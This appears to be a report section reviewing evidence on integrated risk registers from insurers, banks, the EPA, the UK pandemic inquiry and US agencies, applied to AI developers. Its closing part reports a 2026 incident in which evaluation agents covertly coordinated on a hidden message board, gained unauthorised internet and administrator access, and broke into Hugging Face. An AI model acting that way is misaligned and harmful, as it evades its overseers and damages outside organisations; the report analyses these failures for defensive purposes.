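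This is the most useful finding in the literature for a company deciding what to do first. If an AI developer's security team cannot revoke a stolen credential quickly, the company would probably gain more from fixing that than from merging its registers. The finding may also explain some of the 20% premium, since Hoyt and Liebenberg compared adopters with all other insurers, some of which may have had poor basic controls.

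The evidence against a further gain is weaker than the zeros in the table suggest, because only 19 insurers reached the top two levels. For the five rated excellent, the published p-value implies a range of about −0.15 to +0.04 for the effect, so a small benefit is possible, but one as large as Hoyt and Liebenberg's is unlikely. Level 4 insurers also had, on average, more than eight times the assets of level 2 insurers, so the comparison is partly between very large and medium-sized companies.

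McShane and colleagues chose 2008 because it was an extremely bad year, and S&P expected insurers with strong or excellent ERM to do better in such times. That makes the lack of a benefit more disappointing, but panicked investors may also have sold good and bad insurers alike. The researchers ask whether the problem lies with ERM or with S&P's grades, because some suspect that rating agencies' business relationships with clients distort their ratings.

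### Which parts of a programme help

ERM usually combines several parts, including a senior risk officer, a committee, common measures and reports to the board. In *The Value of Investing in Enterprise Risk Management*, Grace, Leverty and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these parts. They matched a survey of insurers by the consulting firm Tillinghast Towers Perrin with the insurers' financial accounts. According to Gatzert and Martin, an earlier version used surveys from 2004 and 2006 and covered 523 insurers.

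One outcome was cost efficiency, the lowest cost at which a company could have produced its output divided by what it actually spent. An insurer that spends $100 million on work that an efficient competitor could do for $80 million scores 0.8. Insurers with a dedicated risk manager performed better, as did those with an economic capital model, which estimates how much money an insurer needs to survive a very bad year. Insurers also performed better if the risk manager reported to the board or the chief executive. They performed best when they combined a simple capital model with a cross-functional committee that acted as risk manager and reported directly to the board or chief executive.

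These results tentatively suggest that an AI developer may benefit more from a committee that includes all three functions than from a lone coordinator. G42's governance board is roughly such a committee. The results also suggest that the common method of measurement doesn't have to be elaborate. However, the survey covered only one consulting firm's clients, who may have been unusually interested in risk management. An efficient insurer is also not necessarily a safe one, because a committee can save money by removing necessary checks as well as duplicated ones.

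By contrast, the earlier version of the study found that insurers with a chief risk officer were less efficient at earning revenue, although they controlled their costs better. Grace and colleagues suggested that risk officers or committees may have stopped insurers from selling high-risk products. An investor might see that as a drawback of ERM, while a regulator might think the risk officer was doing the job properly.

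### Central oversight with local freedom to act

The closest statistical evidence on federated registers comes from a survey answered by 295 of Denmark's 500 largest companies. The survey separately measured how far each company had formal, company-wide ERM and how far its junior managers and employees could reduce risks or pursue opportunities without prior approval from top management.

Companies with formal enterprise risk management (ERM) managed risk more effectively. Local freedom on its own was associated with less effective risk management, unless employees and junior managers were competent at handling risk. Companies that combined formal ERM with local freedom did better overall when the central system also made people throughout the organisation aware of risks and willing to deal with them. It also helped when leaders involved employees in decisions.

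These results fit the idea that a central office and the teams do different jobs. The office can compare foreseeable risks and spot those that several departments share, but it will usually hear about a new problem later than the people who work with the system. An engineer who must wait for a committee before cutting off a server loses the advantage of noticing first. Letting her act at once may not help either if she can't tell an ordinary error from an escaping agent.

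The Danish result would therefore support giving teams both authority and training, alongside a central list. It less clearly supports federated registers, because the researchers measured freedom to act rather than who kept which list. A company could give its engineers just as much freedom under a single integrated register.

The survey also combined two kinds of freedom that an AI developer should treat separately. Letting an engineer halt a run without approval usually risks wasting some computing time, whereas letting her start a dangerous one may put outsiders at risk. A company could easily allow the first and forbid the second, but the survey cannot show how that would work out.

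Survey answers can be biased because people are describing their own company. A manager who built the central system, for example, has some reason to think it works. The survey also compares companies rather than following them through a change, so it doesn't show whether ERM made them effective or effective companies found ERM easier to introduce.

### Lower volatility, except in the crisis

Other studies examine whether integration makes results steadier. *The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost of Reducing Risk* (Eckles, Hoyt and Miller, 2011) starts with a model of why a company might get more protection for the same money by considering all its risks together.

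In an invented example of the model, a legal department has a 10% chance of a $4 million loss. An underwriting department has an 8% chance of a $5 million loss and a 2% chance of a $20 million loss. Each loss has an expected value of $0.4 million and costs the same amount to insure against. Each department has $0.4 million to spend. The legal department insures against its only risk, and the underwriting department insures against the $20 million loss. This leaves the company with an 8% chance of losing $5 million.

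A manager who controlled the whole $0.8 million would insure both underwriting risks and leave the legal risk uninsured. The company would then have a 10% chance of losing $4 million. Its expected loss would be $0.4 million either way, but its losses would vary less, with the standard deviation falling from about $1.36 million to $1.20 million.

In much of this literature, "risk" means the spread of losses, as it does in this example. The company reduces that spread but not the average loss, so expected harm stays the same. A register ranked only by expected annual loss would not have helped the manager, because it would show a three-way tie.

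Eckles and colleagues tested the idea on 354 listed US insurers, 69 of which adopted ERM between 1995 and 2008. They again identified adopters by searching public documents, and they corrected statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to adopt. On average, the volatility of an adopter's daily share returns fell by 13.9%. The reduction grew from 12.3% in the year of adoption to 17.5% two years later, as one would expect if ERM takes time to introduce. Profits relative to volatility also rose.

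The main estimate excludes 2008. When Eckles and colleagues added that year but dropped the most volatile 1.5% or 3% of observations, the effect was smaller but still significant. When they kept every observation, it was no longer significant (p = 0.308). They regard the extreme values as noise, which is defensible for estimating the effect in an ordinary year. But they also note that the trimming probably removes companies close to bankruptcy, which risk management is supposed to prevent. For questions about disasters, the estimate with all the data deserves more weight, and it is inconclusive.

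According to Gatzert and Martin, Pagach and Warr (2010) found a similar but narrower effect. Pagach and Warr compared 106 US companies, more than half of them financial, in the two years before and the two years after each appointed a chief risk officer between 1992 and 2004. Share price volatility fell significantly, but they found no other significant effects across the whole sample. Since they examined at least eight measures, one significant result is not very strong evidence. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third.

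Earnings also became steadier in companies whose share price had risen abnormally on the day of the announcement. Pagach and Warr assumed that these companies had more to gain from ERM. Investors may instead have recognised companies that were about to do well.

### Eight studies and a generous count

Gatzert and Martin reviewed eight studies of ERM's effect on value or performance and concluded that all eight found at least some positive effect. The table lists the same studies, but its last column shows whether each result supports integration itself, which is a stricter test.

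| Study | Sample | How the researchers identified ERM | Result | Does it support integration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2008) | 120 US companies, 1992–2003 | Hiring of a chief risk officer | No general share price reaction | No |
| Hoyt and Liebenberg (2008) | 125 US insurers, 2000–2005 | Keyword search | Q about 17% higher | Yes |
| Gordon, Loeb and Tseng (2009) | 112 US companies, 2005 | Index that the researchers built | Higher returns if ERM suited the company | Yes, but the test is partly circular |
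| Pagach and Warr (2010) | 106 US companies, 1992–2004 | Hiring of a chief risk officer | Lower share price volatility, little else | Weakly |
| Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) | 117 US insurers, 1998–2005 | Keyword search | Q about 20% higher | Yes, but it overlaps with the 2008 version |
| McShane and colleagues | 82 insurers, 2008 | S&P grades | No gain beyond good traditional management | No |
| Tahir and Razali (2011) | 528 Malaysian companies, 2007 | Commercial database | Positive but not significant | No |
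| Grace and colleagues | 523 insurers, 2004 and 2006 | Survey | Better cost efficiency with some parts of ERM | Yes, for those parts |

Four of the eight studies support integration fairly clearly, and two of those are versions of the same work. Gordon, Loeb and Tseng propose that the value of ERM depends on how well it suits a company's size, complexity, competition, uncertainty and board. They derived the pattern of a good fit from the 53 companies with the highest returns, then tested whether companies close to that pattern had higher returns in the same year, so some relationship was likely to appear even if ERM had no effect.

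Hiring a chief risk officer is also a rough sign of integration. In one survey of 123 organisations, those with such an officer had gone further with ERM. But a new officer may be replacing an old one, or may have the title without a company-wide programme.

Newer studies have larger samples but similar problems. *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations* (2025) covers non-financial companies from 2004 to 2014. Its measure gives a company one point each for a holistic risk process, a chief risk officer and an independent risk committee on the board. The share of companies with ERM rose from 23% to 42%. The researchers interpret their results as further signs of long-term benefits. Yet a company can score two out of three by appointing a chief risk officer and forming the committee, even if its departments never compare their risks. The measure also relies on what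 companies disclose, so it may miss those that run ERM without describing it.

*Enterprise risk management and corporate financial outcomes* covers 184 large Indian companies from 2015 to 2022. Companies that disclosed more about their risk management had a higher Tobin's Q and less debt. To test whether success was causing the disclosure, the researchers used the average disclosure score in each industry and year to predict each company's score. This test assumes that an industry's average affects a company's value only through that company's own practices. That is doubtful, because an industry that grows quickly or faces strict regulators may have both higher valuations and fuller disclosure.

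### Well-run companies may adopt it first

The 2025 study also provides some of the clearest evidence of selection. Companies with higher ERM scores had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, were less likely to have corrected their published accounts, and had more financial experts on their audit committees. ERM may have caused some of these differences, but a company with capable directors and reliable accounts might do well with or without ERM, and would also be more likely to adopt it. Gatzert and Martin found that, across seven studies, adoption was most consistently linked to being large and having more institutional owners.

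In *Abandoning Silos for Integration*, Lundqvist (2014) found that banks with more developed ERM had lower spreads on credit default swaps, which means that investors charged less to insure against the banks' default. But credit ratings had no significant relationship with ERM once she controlled for the general quality of corporate governance. Together, the results suggest that ERM may have some value of its own, but that researchers can mistake the benefits of good governance for benefits of ERM if they don't measure governance separately.

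A stronger study would follow similar companies after some of them had to integrate their risk management for reasons unrelated to how well they were run, such as a new law that applied only above a certain size. US insurance regulators introduced a similar rule in 2015, when they began to require a risk and solvency assessment from insurers with at least $500 million in annual premiums, or from groups with at least $1 billion. Researchers could compare insurers just above and just below the threshold, although they could not attribute any effect of the whole assessment to a risk register alone.

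### Savings that AI developers may not share

Some of the benefits insurers get from integration hardly apply to AI developers. An insurer that sells both life insurance and annuities has risks that partly offset each other, because when customers live longer it pays less on life insurance and more on annuities. By managing the two together, it can avoid buying protection it does not need. An AI developer's risks more often make each other worse, as when an agent's escape can also lead to a lawsuit.

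A developer could still gain by moving money to the most important risks, as in the model with the legal and underwriting departments, or by finding a cheap fix that reduces losses in several places. Researchers have not established how much of the insurers' gain came from each source. *Enterprise Risk Management and the Cost of Capital* notes that earlier studies argued that ERM might create value in several ways but lacked evidence for them.

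ERM can lead a company to take more risk. McShane and colleagues explain that its purpose is to place risks where the company has an advantage, rather than to minimise them. They cite evidence that insurers hedge their investments so that they can take more risk in underwriting, their main business. An AI developer's main business is building more capable models. If an integrated register showed that legal and security exposure had fallen, managers might use the spare capacity for risk to release a model sooner. If shareholders welcomed the earlier release, Tobin's Q would rise.

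### Harm to outsiders and rare disasters

A share price, like a dollar score in a register, reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company is likely to pay for it. Suppose a better register prevents a cyberattack that would have cost hospitals $5 billion, of which the developer would have paid $200 million in settlements. Investors would see a benefit of at most $200 million, or none if nobody could have traced the attack to the developer's model. A study of share values could therefore miss most of the public benefit of integration, or make a company look better for shifting risk onto others.

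Even with a better measure of harm, it would be hard to tell whether integration prevents rare disasters. If a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, Hoyt and Liebenberg's 60 or so company-years with ERM would include no catastrophe about 94% of the time, even if ERM made no difference. To detect reliably that integration halves such a risk, a study would need around 47,000 company-years with it and as many without (at 5% significance and 80% power). There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so no one will collect that much data.

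Researchers could learn more from events that happen often, such as agents escaping their developer's control during tests. A developer that recorded 80 such events one year and 40 the next, with the same amount of testing and the same definition, could be fairly confident that something had changed. It could also check whether staff fixed the causes faster after it adopted a common register. These figures would measure what people did about known risks more directly than a share price can. They would not show whether the register had made a catastrophe less likely, since the events that lead to one may differ from the common ones.

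## What happened when organisations put their risks on one list

Researchers and official investigators have sometimes traced whether individual risks on an organisation's list led to a decision. Their cases come from banks, government agencies and a few large companies, and none involves an AI developer. The investigators usually knew how events had turned out, which can make a missed warning look clearer than it was at the time.

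### Banks that shared what they knew before the 2007 losses

In the second half of 2007, several of the world's largest banks lost heavily on US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool debt and divide it into slices. Owners of the "super-senior" slices bear losses last, so many banks treated these slices as almost risk-free and kept large amounts.

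The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) examined why some large banks and securities firms had lost much less than others. Seven regulators from five countries sent a questionnaire to eleven firms and then met their senior managers.

One difference was that some of the banks that did well shared information between their businesses. Their consumer lending staff saw that more borrowers were defaulting, and colleagues who were stockpiling mortgage debt for new CDOs used this information to limit what they held. Managers at some banks took their worries to top executives as early as the summer of 2006. This gave the executives up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap, and they made one plan for the whole bank instead of relying on each business to cut back by itself.

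At banks that did badly, some managers noticed that lenders were lowering their standards, while others in the same bank kept adding similar loans. Several banks had a larger total exposure than they had realised. Senior managers at nearly all eleven firms were discussing the problem by the first half of 2007, but by then it was becoming too difficult to shed that exposure.

In some banks the treasury, the department that manages a bank's cash and funding, linked the separate businesses and charged them for risks they created for the whole bank. To use invented figures, suppose a trading desk earns $3 million a year by promising to lend $1 billion to an investment fund if the fund's other lenders withdraw. If the treasury charges the desk 0.4% for that promise, or $4 million, the desk loses $1 million and has a reason to stop. Banks with weaker controls often did not charge for such promises,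 and many later had to provide the money.

A shared scale did not help if the numbers on it were wrong. Most of the banks used value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Some of the banks that got into trouble assumed that super-senior CDOs would be as stable as top-rated corporate debt. A $20 billion holding might then appear as a possible loss of $100 million and rank below a much smaller but more volatile portfolio. Managers at the more successful banks used several measures, sometimes including the full face value of a holding. They also tested their valuations once the turmoil began, for instance by selling a small part of a holding to see what price it got.

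The supervisors' comparison supports sharing information and making decisions for the whole company, but it is weaker evidence for a common register, which they did not examine. They did not name the banks or say how many followed each practice. Other differences may explain the results. Some of the successful banks had executives with more experience in capital markets, and executives at some of the unsuccessful banks had pushed harder for growth. Some banks saw the risk and accepted it. The Senior Supervisors Group called its findings interim and published them on March 6, 2008, ten days before JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

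### The EPA's ranking and Congress's money

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came much closer to making a common register. It ran separate programmes for air, water, pesticides and waste, mostly under separate laws. About 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems across these programmes and published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

They ranked the problems four times: by cancer risk, by other health risks, by ecological damage, and by other harm, such as damage to property and crops. They did not merge the four rankings, so they did not have to decide how to weigh cancer cases against ecological damage. Data were poor for many of the problems, so they relied heavily on judgement.

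The rankings did not match the agency's priorities. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, ranked near the top for cancer risk but received little of the agency's effort. Hazardous waste sites received much more, although they generally ranked lower. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion, as polls showed high concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming.

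The laws of the time give an idea of the size of the funding gap. In 1986 Congress authorised $8.5 billion over five years for Superfund, the hazardous waste cleanup programme, or about $1.7 billion a year. In 1988 it authorised $10 million a year for three years in grants to help states deal with radon.

This 170-to-1 ratio does not prove that the money was spent on the wrong risks. A household can test for radon cheaply, while cleaning up a contaminated site may take years. As with the shared credential, the largest risk may not be the best one to spend on. The EPA also noted that some problems may have ranked low because the agency was already working on them. Cutting a programme because its risk ranked low would then bring the risk back. A company that ranks entries by current risk could easily make the same mistake.

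The events that followed are a fairly good test of whether a ranking can redirect money. William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientific advisers, to review the rankings. The board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) compared the risks again using newer data. It also described how Congress had passed a new law for each problem as it became obvious, with inconsistent and uncoordinated goals and tactics, even for the same pollutants. Reilly promoted setting priorities by risk, and his assistant administrator for policy, Terry Davies, said the agency was already changing how it thought.

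But Superfund's authorised funding stayed at $1.7 billion a year. In November 1990, about six weeks after the advisers delivered their report, Congress extended the programme for three years with another $5.1 billion.

In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, Morgenstern (1987) had already given reasons why the agency would find it hard to set priorities objectively: detailed instructions in its laws, pressure from politicians and the public, bureaucratic habits and poor data. Reilly could not spend Superfund's money on radon, because Congress had raised it for waste sites. Other agencies had the main authority over some of the highest-ranked problems, such as workers' exposure to chemicals.

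Some highly ranked problems did get more attention, but the ranking was probably not the main reason. In September 1987, seven months after the EPA published its ranking, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase down chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but negotiators had been working on the issue for years. Indoor air pollution and global warming had also ranked high, but in 1991 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, still cited both as examples of problems that remained after the country had spent close to $1 trillion on pollution control in 20 years.

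The ranking had a clearer effect on the debate over what the agency was for. EPA Journal (1991), the agency's own magazine, asked whether Congress and the EPA should use comparative risk to set priorities and whether the science was good enough. Later, people who wanted cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections used the 1987 ranking against their opponents. Staff asked to rank their own programme against a colleague's will probably expect the results to be used against them too, and may score defensively.

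### A pandemic at the top of the list

Britain's government had ranked a pandemic at the top of its list of risks for 15 years when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was nevertheless ill prepared.

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit at the centre of government, compiled two risk assessments with other departments. One covered domestic emergencies over five years and included most infectious diseases. The other covered national security risks over 20 years. The unit combined them in 2019, too late for anyone to judge whether the merger helped. But the domestic assessment had long let officials compare risks that belonged to different departments.

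For each risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimated its likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza ranked as the most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 onwards. In 2018 the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, received a briefing that put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and deaths in the worst case at 750,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic in 15 years is about 37%.

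The assessments had only one other scenario for a new infectious disease, which officials based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 101–1,000 deaths; 2,000–10,000 other casualties |
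| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 other casualties |

The death estimates for the two diseases on the 2019 list were not comparable. Officials estimated 820,000 deaths from influenza without counting any response, because they thought the effects of a response were too hard to predict. For the other disease, they estimated 200 deaths, assuming that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The first figure was therefore close to inherent risk and the second close to residual risk. A planner who saw them side by side had little reason to ask what would happen if contact tracing failed.

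Hallett found that the influenza scenario implied to people throughout the system that they did not need to prepare separately for another disease on that scale. Planners also treated mass illness as inevitable, so they planned how to cope with it and gave little thought to preventing it. They did not work out what testing, tracing and isolating people would require. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, had told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment inconsistently in decisions about prevention. He raised the matter twice more in 2014.

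Several entries also gave false reassurance. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Scores on the Welsh government's register indicated that the government had become better at handling a pandemic, but a senior official later admitted that the entries were too general and the risk scores too low.

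Northern Ireland's health department described the problem better. Its 2018–2019 register warned that the health and care sector might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The department did too little about this risk, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

So the common list affected what people did. It focused them on influenza, but it also helped to distract them from a wider range of diseases. Hallett could not compare Britain with a similar country that had no such list, and Britain might have prepared even less without one. The head of the Secretariat also told the inquiry that the Secretariat lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. Still, Hallett rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had already caused outbreaks.

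The UK government has since set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, which gives a group of ministers clear responsibility. It has also opened its risk assessment to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises, both of which make it more likely that someone will ask to see the plan.

### Thirteen US agencies link their lists

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2019) examined whether 23 US federal agencies had connected their cybersecurity work to enterprise risk management (ERM). This is close to a federated arrangement. Nearly all the agencies had appointed someone to take charge of cybersecurity risk, but most had done less well at the rest:

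- 22 had a cybersecurity risk executive
- 16 had no complete cybersecurity risk strategy
- 11 had no complete process for assessing cybersecurity risk across the agency
- 13 had no complete process for coordinating cybersecurity with ERM

GAO made 58 recommendations and has tracked the agencies' responses. All 13 agencies that needed to improve their coordination have satisfied GAO that they did so. The Department of Health and Human Services was first, in February 2020, and the EPA was last, in March 2024. About half took more than two years.

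The table shows what some of them gave GAO as evidence.

| Agency | Evidence | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | The information security chief became a voting member of the ERM council | 2020 |
| Transportation | A revised procedure for adding cybersecurity risks to the ERM process | 2020 |
| Treasury | An ERM council that includes the Chief Information Officer's staff | 2022 |
| State | A cybersecurity risk register, and a board that considers its entries for the department-wide register | 2023 |

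These changes should help, because an information security chief with a vote can object when a council ranks a serious weakness below an office move. But GAO generally concludes only that an agency is now "better positioned" to deal with its risks. It does not report whether any agency reallocated money, repaired its systems faster or suffered fewer break-ins as a result.

At the Department of Transportation, such a link remained incomplete. GAO accepted the department's coordination procedure in April 2020, but nearly five years later the department still had not finished a cybersecurity risk strategy. At GAO's last update, it also had not shown that its policies required a department-wide assessment of cybersecurity risks. It could therefore send these risks to senior leaders without having agreed how much risk it would tolerate.

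GAO recommended that eight agencies require staff to use risk assessments when deciding which known weaknesses to fix first. This came closer to testing whether risk assessments affect what agencies do. All eight have since changed their policies or procedures, but again the evidence is limited to written rules and doesn't show whether staff follow them.

Agencies also described problems that a better list would not solve. All 23 had trouble hiring and keeping cybersecurity managers, and 19 struggled with conflicts between security and daily operations. GAO asked the White House budget office to help agencies share successful ways of handling such conflicts and of including cybersecurity in ERM. As of March 2024, GAO had received no information about whether the office had done so.

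### Registers as a record for auditors

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued that the demand for evidence can change how organisations manage risk. Outsiders can't easily see whether managers exercise good judgement, but they can check whether a register exists, whether each entry has an owner and whether a committee approved it. Organisations therefore tend to put their effort into procedures that leave a record. Staff can also come to worry more about being able to defend themselves later than about the risk.

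Power's *The risk management of nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis, argues that the "logic of the audit trail" in enterprise risk management (ERM) encourages organisations to manage risks within their own boundaries and neglect their connections with other organisations. A bank could document its controls perfectly and still fail because other banks held the same assets. Power concluded that the security ERM provides is at best limited to certain states of the world and at worst illusory.

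GAO's follow-up fits part of this argument, because auditors in Washington can read a new procedure but would need far more time to find out whether it changed anyone's decision. The missing British SARS plan also fits, because for more than a decade a statement that the plan existed was enough to complete that part of the assessment.

Power's argument implies that a person who checks a register should also check a sample of what it refers to. An AI developer's internal auditor, for example, might choose five measures that staff have marked as complete and ask to see each one work. The argument does not imply that organisations should keep fewer records. Without officials' written claim to have a SARS plan, the inquiry could not have discovered that it was missing.

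### What a common format leaves out

*The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo, 2017) compares enterprise risk management in two large organisations in Italy and follows how it changed. *The dynamics of (dis)integration in enterprise risk management* (Palermo, 2018) summarises what happened in each.

In the first organisation, the risk staff wrote a long list of abstract categories meant to cover everything from an explosion at a plant to a compliance mistake. People across the organisation assessed their risks with the same template so that the risk staff could combine the answers. But some risks, such as those from commodities, did not fit and needed separate processes, which the managers concerned took more seriously than the common one. The common process was highly visible, but some people doubted that it helped anyone manage the business.

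The second organisation used a short list of prompts, such as changes in the industry or in how the company rewarded staff. Managers discussed these in workshops and tried to estimate how far each might push financial results away from target. The discussions covered more and more topics and became part of ordinary work such as budgeting. Managers found them useful, but it became harder to distinguish risk management from other planning.

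Then the second organisation had a corporate crisis. People inside and outside it asked what the risk staff had been doing and demanded a more formal procedure. The organisation adopted one much like the first organisation's, and it soon lost its relevance to managers too.

The researchers argue that this pressure is built into integration. Combining risks requires a common format, and every format leaves something out. A broad list of standard categories omits local detail, for example, and an informal discussion leaves little for an outsider to inspect. People who still have to manage what is missing set up their own process or press for changes to the common one.

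At an AI developer, a register that requires a yearly likelihood and a dollar loss would work well for server failures but poorly for a new kind of agent behaviour, which staff may have seen only twice and cannot put a cost on. Safety researchers would probably describe that behaviour in their own document, which might become the list they use within a year. A field for observations that nobody can score yet would make this less likely, though it could still happen.

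Two organisations are too few to show that every integrated system fails in this way, and the crisis in one of them may have mattered more than the format. The study does suggest that managers should treat a team's private list as a warning sign and find out what the common list lacks before they ban the private one.

### Meetings in which managers defend their scores

Other researchers have replied to critics like Power with examples of risk staff who made formal tools useful. *Managing Risks: A New Framework* (2012), by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, describes Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company. Its chief risk officer ran workshops in which employees anonymously scored each risk from 1 to 5 on its impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls. The group then discussed the scores, agreed on a view, recommended actions and named an owner for each major risk.

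Scores from 1 to 5 have the mathematical faults of any risk grid, but here they were mostly useful for revealing disagreement. If five engineers give the controls on a transformer a 4 and a sixth gives them a 1, the sixth may know something the others don't. Anonymous voting makes it easier to give the low score, and the others can learn the reason for it in the discussion.

Hydro One is the clearest of these cases of a ranking that led to spending. The company allocated hundreds of millions of dollars mainly to projects that reduced risk effectively for their cost. Its risk staff brought in technical experts to challenge the engineers' plans, and managers had to defend their proposals to their peers and senior executives.

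*How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), a study of two British banks by Hall, Mikes and Millo, found that risk managers gained influence when they made tools that other managers could understand and stayed involved in interpreting them. A risk officer who sends round a spreadsheet and waits for replies provides a tool but doesn't help interpret it.

This research shows that a register can be more than paperwork, but the researchers chose organisations where risk staff were interesting to study, and they observed influence, not a reduction in losses. An electricity company also has decades of data on equipment that fails in familiar ways. Its engineers can estimate the effect of a new transformer much more accurately than an AI developer can estimate the effect of a new safeguard on a model it has not finished training.

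### When a ranking leads to money, staff or a halt

The rankings changed spending when the people who received them controlled the relevant budget. Hydro One's executives could fund a project at the meeting where they compared it with others, whereas Reilly needed Congress to change the law. An AI developer can create the same obstacle by sending its register to a committee that cannot take engineers away from a product launch. The banks' treasuries could act between meetings by charging a business for the risk it created. A developer could likewise charge a team that wants to run agents with internet access for the extra monitoring, though the price would be partly guesswork.

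Finding staff is harder, because ranking a risk highly does not supply people with the right skills. Northern Ireland's health department and the US agencies had identified their weaknesses but still lacked the people or resources to deal with them. An entry is more useful if it states what the organisation would need and what it has now. Hallett recommends working from the risk to the capabilities it requires, and from existing capabilities back to the size of the risk. If a developer's register assumes that someone will read every alert within ten minutes, but one person is on call for 300 alerts an hour, the likelihood score is wrong.

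Whoever reads the list must also be able to check that its entries are accurate. The more successful banks sold a few assets to check their valuations, and British officials could have asked for the SARS plan at any time in 11 years. An AI developer could run an agent in a copy of its test environment to see whether the listed controls stop it.

None of these organisations used a ranking to stop something dangerous within hours. The nearest examples are banks that stayed out of some CDO and investment fund businesses because they judged the funding risk too high, and those decisions took months. Some banks had limits that should have forced them to stop growing, but staff freely exceeded them while senior managers pushed for earnings. A developer that wants a register entry to halt a run would have to specify which reading triggers the halt and who stops the run. Even then, staff will learn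 to ignore the limit if executives let the first few breaches pass.

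## How warnings passed between teams in the 2026 incidents

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times in the weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, includes enough dates to trace each warning from the people who first saw it towards the people who could have acted on it. The report is the company's own account. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but the independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI responded.

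### Who knew what before July 20

In the table, a dash means OpenAI does not report anyone noticing at the time. The "message board" is a set of notes that agents left for each other on an internal server for software packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | — |
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet; an internal team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access | That team |
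| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server | — |
| June 27 | After a security alert, responders find agents using the message board to move through the network | Responders and on-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find the administrator-level break-in and open a security incident | Responders and the leaders in charge of incidents, who do not know about the message board |
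| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI does not name who approved this |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | — |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | — |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected | Staff who follow the news, but nobody connects it to the agents |
| July 19 | A new alert leads responders to begin stopping the evaluation | Responders |
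| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Executives and teams across the company |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face hack by comparing findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) says that, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI's own dates are compatible with that account.

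OpenAI's question on July 17 was reasonable for a customer to ask. Someone who knew that agents in a hacking test had previously got onto the internet might instead have asked whether OpenAI was the intruder.

OpenAI's account first mentions outside counsel in the company-wide response that began once staff understood the scope of the July attack. It describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist counsel. Agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it involved an outside company and its users, which is usually reason enough to seek legal advice.

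### What one team saw in May

OpenAI has not named the internal team that saw the message board in late May or explained why the observation was not passed on. By July 5 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we" had not been aware of the agents' covert communications at that point, although two groups of employees had already seen them.

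The second group was the responders who investigated the alert on June 27. They appear to have worked in the same part of the company as the people who handled the July outage, so the information was probably not shared within the security function, as well as not being shared between functions. A register that combines safety and security risks would only indirectly address the failure within the security function. A log of earlier cases that responders search at the start of each new incident would be enough to fix it.

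Without this information, the people in charge saw the July 5 incident as a compromised server, which they secured and rebuilt. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The rebuild also erased the message board the agents used to communicate, which the responders' leaders did not know was there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that clearing the board was a side effect, although the Axios article makes it sound deliberate.

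If those leaders had known that agents had been exchanging notes for nearly eight weeks and had already found one route to the internet, they would have had good reason to expect another attempt. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart.

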